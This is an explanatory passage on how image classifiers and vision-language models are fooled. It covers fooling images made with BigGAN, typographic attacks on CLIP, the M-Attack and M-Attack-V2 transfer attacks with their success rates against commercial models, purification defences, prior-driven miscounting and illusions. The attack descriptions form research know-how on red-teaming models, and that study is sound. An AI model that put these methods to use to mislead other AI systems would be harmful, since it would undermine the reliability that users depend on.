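Each image was made using two of the classifiers, each with a different target label, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An evolutionary search adjusted BigGAN's input until each classifier gave its own target label a high confidence score. Using a generator kept the images from looking like static. All of them contained object-like forms, though some were hard to describe. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of labels and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images.

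Sixty people each judged 168 of these images by choosing between the two target labels, with no time limit, and every image received ten judgements. On the images designed to set it against another classifier, each classifier predicted individual people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority view of the other people who had seen the same image predicted those choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people had labelled alike, or when people said they were certain.

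This result is partly due to how the researchers chose the images. Two classifiers gave opposite answers on each image, so a person's answer had to match exactly one of them. The four classifiers' average agreement with people therefore had to be about 50 per cent, even if all four agree with people on nearly every ordinary photograph.

The selection still allowed individual classifiers to score above or below 50 per cent. If one had sorted these images as people do, it would have scored above 50 per cent and the others below. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose choices followed one classifier's scores, with a realistic amount of variation. That classifier predicted 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the simulated choices. In the real data, no classifier was clearly closer to people than the others.

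A fairer test uses classifiers that the search had not targeted. When the same four classifiers judged images designed to make two of the others disagree, they agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other highly ranked robust classifiers that had not been used to make or select the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these 17 classifiers were on average a little more than halfway from guessing to human agreement.

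Even this comparison probably makes the classifiers look somewhat worse than they are. The images came from a search for disagreement among robust networks, with no similar search for disagreement among people. The 17 classifiers are also robust networks, and they agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time.

These results are compatible with the strong effects Gaziv and colleagues found. Adversarial training controls how a network responds to small changes to its training photographs, but does not directly control how it responds to pictures that differ more, as BigGAN's images can. Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that those with higher accuracy under attack agreed more with people.

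## Are models that combine images and language still fooled?

Most of the networks described so far learned only from labeled pictures. Image-and-language models also learn from a vast amount of text, which gives them wider knowledge of what things are like and where they usually appear. Many can also reason in words about a whole picture before answering. If classifiers are easy to fool because they lack this knowledge, these models should be much harder to fool.

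In a typical design, an image encoder, often a vision transformer, divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A picture 336 pixels wide and high gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 pixels across. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question together and writes its answer one word at a time.

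A perturbation to the pixels changes the encoder's output before the language model receives it. If the numbers for a dog now resemble those for a cake, the language model applies what it has learned about cakes. An attacker can also add words to the picture, because these models can read them.

### An apple with a paper label

CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, compares a picture with captions that the user supplies and picks the best match, rather than writing its own sentences. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) examined what single units inside CLIP respond to. One unit responded to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man.

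If a word has the same effect inside a network as the object it names, the network can mistake the word for the object. CLIP labelled an apple an iPod when a handwritten note on it read "iPod", and the word "pizza" made it label a dog a pizza, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls these *typographic attacks* and says they need only pen and paper.

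CLIP made this mistake because it had learned to read. A classifier that cannot read would have treated the note as a few dark lines. CLIP also had to choose from the captions it was given, and users soon found that better-worded captions made such errors much less common. A model that writes its own answer can mention both the apple and the note.

Text in an image still influences later models. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. Adding each subject's name to its picture, such as "Adidas", lowered counting accuracy by a further 2 to 6 percentage points. These names weren't false, so the test doesn't show whether a false label would still make a model mistake an apple for an iPod.

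A false statement in the question can have a larger effect. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 simple figures, such as two plain lines, and falsely stated that one side was slightly larger. When the model said that one side looked larger, it picked the side named in the false statement 84 per cent of the time.

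### Perturbed photographs and commercial models

Companies keep the weights of models such as GPT and Claude secret, so attackers design altered images on public models and try them on the secret ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with public versions of CLIP in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their method, M-Attack, alters a photograph until the CLIP encoders represent it much as they represent an unrelated target picture. They made 100 such images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, and asked commercial models to describe them.

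They also had the attacked model describe the target picture, then used a language model to score how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a score above 0.3 as a success. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stronger version, M-Attack-V2, and tests both versions on much newer models. The table gives success rates from the two papers at a budget of 16/255.

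| Model attacked | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7, with reasoning | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

OpenAI's models became harder to fool after GPT-5, while Anthropic's became easier to fool. A different language model judged the results for the newest models, but that is unlikely to explain large changes in opposite directions. Anthropic's newer encoder may be more similar to the public encoders used to calculate the attacks, though outsiders cannot check this.

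The standard for success is loose. The researchers also had people write keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the model's description. With M-Attack-V2, 69 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, but only 20 per cent matched all of them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 99 and 48 per cent. The attack therefore often made a model describe something related to the target but not the whole scene.

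Smaller changes were less effective. With a budget of 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 13 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 20 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 57 per cent on Grok 4.7. With 8/255, the rates were 44, 51 and 98 per cent. These figures come from only 100 pairs of pictures. In a test with 1,000 pairs at 16/255, the rates were 53, 52 and 97 per cent.

People looking for the changes often miss them, though they notice many of the larger ones. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures and asked which were altered. When pictures were altered by up to 16 steps, participants picked out 42 per cent of them and wrongly suspected 2 per cent of the unaltered ones. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 27 and 7 per cent.

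Cleaning the pictures first can block the attack. In tests on GPT-4o, JPEG compression hardly helped, but using an image generator to remove the perturbation cut M-Attack-V2's success rate to 72 per cent at a mild setting and 7 per cent at a strong one. At the strong setting, the generator comes close to drawing a new picture, so it could also remove details that the model needs. The attackers had not designed their perturbations to survive this cleaning, so an attack designed to survive it might succeed more often.

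Unlike an ordinary classifier, these models can respond without naming an object. When earlier attacks failed to produce the target description, some models described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". This happened in 6 to 21 per cent of failures on GPT-4o, depending on the attack, and in 45 to 76 per cent on Gemini 2.0.

A model could in principle respond to a fooling image in the same way, by describing it as noise. M-Attack and its successor do not test whether models do this, because they start from photographs. CLIP's strong matches between noise and captions do not test it either, because CLIP cannot write a description.

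### Answering from what is usual

A model's wider knowledge can also cause errors on images without a calculated perturbation. Vo and colleagues showed five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) a puma with five legs and asked how many legs it had. When the models were wrong, they usually answered four. The table gives their average accuracy.

| What the question was about | Correct answers |
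|---|---|
| Legs of an animal with one leg added | 2.1% |
| Parts of an altered logo | 6.1% |
| Stars or stripes on an altered flag | 9.3% |
| Pieces on an altered chessboard | 26.3% |
| Rows or columns of an altered game board | 2.3% |
| Shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Original and altered optical illusions (yes or no) | 50.9% |

The average across the seven subjects was 17 per cent. All five models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but this does not prove that they could count, because a model can answer that a puma has four legs without using the picture.

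Other evidence suggests that expectation is the main problem. About 76 per cent of the answers on altered pictures matched the usual number. A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' image encoders was 95 per cent accurate on the leg-counting task, so the encoders had captured the extra leg, but the language models did not use that information. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent on the benchmark, so some of the questions were hard for them too.

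The patterned grids show that an expectation can also come from the picture itself. The grids were newly invented, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Yet when a model miscounted the shapes in the odd cell, more than half of its wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells instead of the contents of that cell.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) reports the same weakness in GPT-5, whose accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent on original pictures to 46.7 per cent on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 46.6 per cent.

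In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied what determines whether a model answers from the picture or from what it expects to see. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model's training would favour a parrot. They used only cases in which the model gave the usual answer without a picture. When shown a clear picture, 11 open models gave the answer that matched it 64 to 82 per cent of the time.

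Both the clarity of the picture and the strength of the expectation mattered. The researchers described their effects with the formula

log[p / (1 − p)] = a · log τ − b · π + c

where p is the probability that the picture wins. The clarity τ is 1 for an unaltered picture and falls towards 0 with blur or noise. The strength π measures how much the model favours the usual answer without a picture, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each model.

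Suppose the picture has a 73 per cent chance of winning when it is clear, and blur then lowers τ from 1 to 1/50. For LLaVA-1.5, one of the models, a is 0.31, so the formula's right-hand side falls by 0.31 × 3.9, or about 1.2, which lowers the chance to about 45 per cent. The formula describes an average tendency and explains only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation between individual cases.

The part of the picture that contradicts the expectation affects the answer most. Turning the eagle grey or blurring it can bring back the answer "parrot", while turning an equal area elsewhere grey has almost no effect. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also relied less on the picture when it was degraded. When the researchers cropped pictures to the unexpected object, these three models gave the answer that matched the picture 83 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 51 per cent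 for random crops of the same size. A random crop may leave the object out, so this comparison shows that the models need to see the object, but not that cropping works better than showing the full picture.

### A train in an office

Expectations about what a scene contains cause similar errors, as they do in ordinary object detectors. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a picture contained a named object. GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

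In a small controlled test, the researchers started with 50 questions about objects that fitted their scenes, then changed the object in each question while keeping the picture and the correct answer the same. For a picture of a baseball field, for example, they asked first about a bat and then about a vehicle, both of which were in the picture. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how often a model's "yes" and "no" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. GPT-5's score fell from 100 to 61, and the scores of three open models fell from at least 96 to about 58.

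On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 79 and the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 80. Two object detectors that can search for any named object scored about 72, somewhat lower than models with a full language component. GPT-5 missed 29 per cent of the objects that were present and reported about one in eight absent objects as present.

These questions tend to involve smaller objects, which are harder to see. But even among objects of similar size, unexpected scenes seem to lower GPT-5's accuracy by about ten points. It found 84 per cent of large objects in this benchmark, compared with 94 per cent in an older one whose objects suit their scenes. For small objects, the figures were 68 and 78 per cent.

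More knowledge of scenes would not necessarily correct these mistakes, since the models have already learned that trains seldom appear in offices. A model needs to detect when an object conflicts with the scene and give more weight to the object.

### Illusions with the trick removed

Famous illusions appear in training data along with their explanations, so a model may recognise the drawing and repeat what people say about it. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested this with ten illusions and altered versions that lacked the trick. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, but the lines in Ullman's version had very different lengths. A drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck.

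Ullman gave credit for the response a person would give. A model could either report the false appearance of a real illusion or explain the trick, but it had to describe an altered version as it actually was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the altered versions as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all the altered versions as illusions.

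Vo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. The models they tested gave the textbook answer for 78 per cent of illusion pictures but were right about only 24 per cent of the altered ones.

Watanabe's tests from October 2026 show a large improvement on simple measurements. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, in a normal version, a reversed version and a version without the features that cause the effect. For 11 of the illusions, half of the pictures without those features contained a real difference of 10 per cent, such as one line being longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the larger side in at least 99 per cent of these cases. Across all 25 illusions, it gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time when asked about physical fact, such as which line was actually longer.

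Watanabe's test only partly repeats Ullman's, because Watanabe removed the arrowheads from the pictures with unequal lines, whereas Ullman kept them. Sonnet can evidently compare plain lines, and it has learned that the lines in the real illusion are equal, but an unequal pair with arrowheads could still mislead it.

The illusory answers reappeared when the question asked how a picture looked. Even after Watanabe told Sonnet that two lines were equal, it gave the illusory answer in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. This isn't necessarily an error, since people also still see the illusion when they know the lines are equal.

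To check whether the model was responding to the picture, Watanabe considered only the answers that named a side and calculated

D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

Reversing the illusion moves the effect to the other side, so a model that always answers "top" would be right for one version and wrong for the other, giving D = 0.5. Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.85 after being told the truth, so its answers depended on features such as the arrowheads. It might have learned a rule about how people describe lines with such arrowheads, and Watanabe's results cannot distinguish that from something more like human vision.

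The failure Ullman described remains for some figures. In the Kanizsa triangle, three shapes with missing wedges make a triangle appear where none is drawn. Watanabe turned the wedges outward, which removes the effect, but Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still reported a triangle in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. They also said two patterns moved or shimmered after Watanabe had removed what causes the apparent movement.

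### Reasoning and zooming in

Reasoning in words gives little protection against perturbations, because it starts from the encoder's output, which the perturbation has already altered. M-Attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on the reasoning model o1, about the same as on GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 in 100, 96 and 99 per cent of cases at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The tests on GPT-6 models used only low effort, so they do not show whether more reasoning would help those models.

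The model o3 can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes flagged the altered area as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final description still resembled the target picture. Enlarging the area sends the same altered pixels through the encoder again. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on o3 in 98 per cent of cases.

Reasoning helps more when the picture is intact. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified real 10 per cent differences in Watanabe's figures 77 per cent of the time without reasoning and 100 per cent with it. On the altered animals, logos and other subjects, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the reasoning got longer, then fell. A model may reason for longer about harder questions, so the fall does not prove that too much reasoning causes errors. On unexpected scenes, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered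 its score from 79.6 to 78.5. Training it on 600 questions of the same kind raised the score to 82.8.

Evidence is mixed on whether isolating the important object helps. Removing the background from the pictures used by Vo and colleagues raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent. Giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its accuracy only from 23 to 25 per cent, partly because it used them for just 30 per cent of the questions. In Vankadaru and DuTell's tests, cropping to the unexpected object reduced seven of nine open models' reliance on the picture by 4.5 to 13.4 percentage points. One likely reason is that cropping can remove something the question refers to, such as the pirate when the question is about what sits on a pirate's shoulder.

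In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, showing the original picture next to the altered one also helped many models, but not all. Claude Sonnet 4 changed little, and the open model Gemma-3-12B became 8 points less accurate.

The newest models are much better at many visual tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached human performance in two-dimensional spatial reasoning (a score of 96.0), though leading models still differ more in reasoning about images than in basic perception. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged three-dimensional relations with 85.7 per cent accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 86.5 per cent, and access to tools to 86.3. Stating the exact thresholds for each relation raised it to 93.2 per cent, so some of the errors came from unclear definitions rather than from failing to examine the picture closely.
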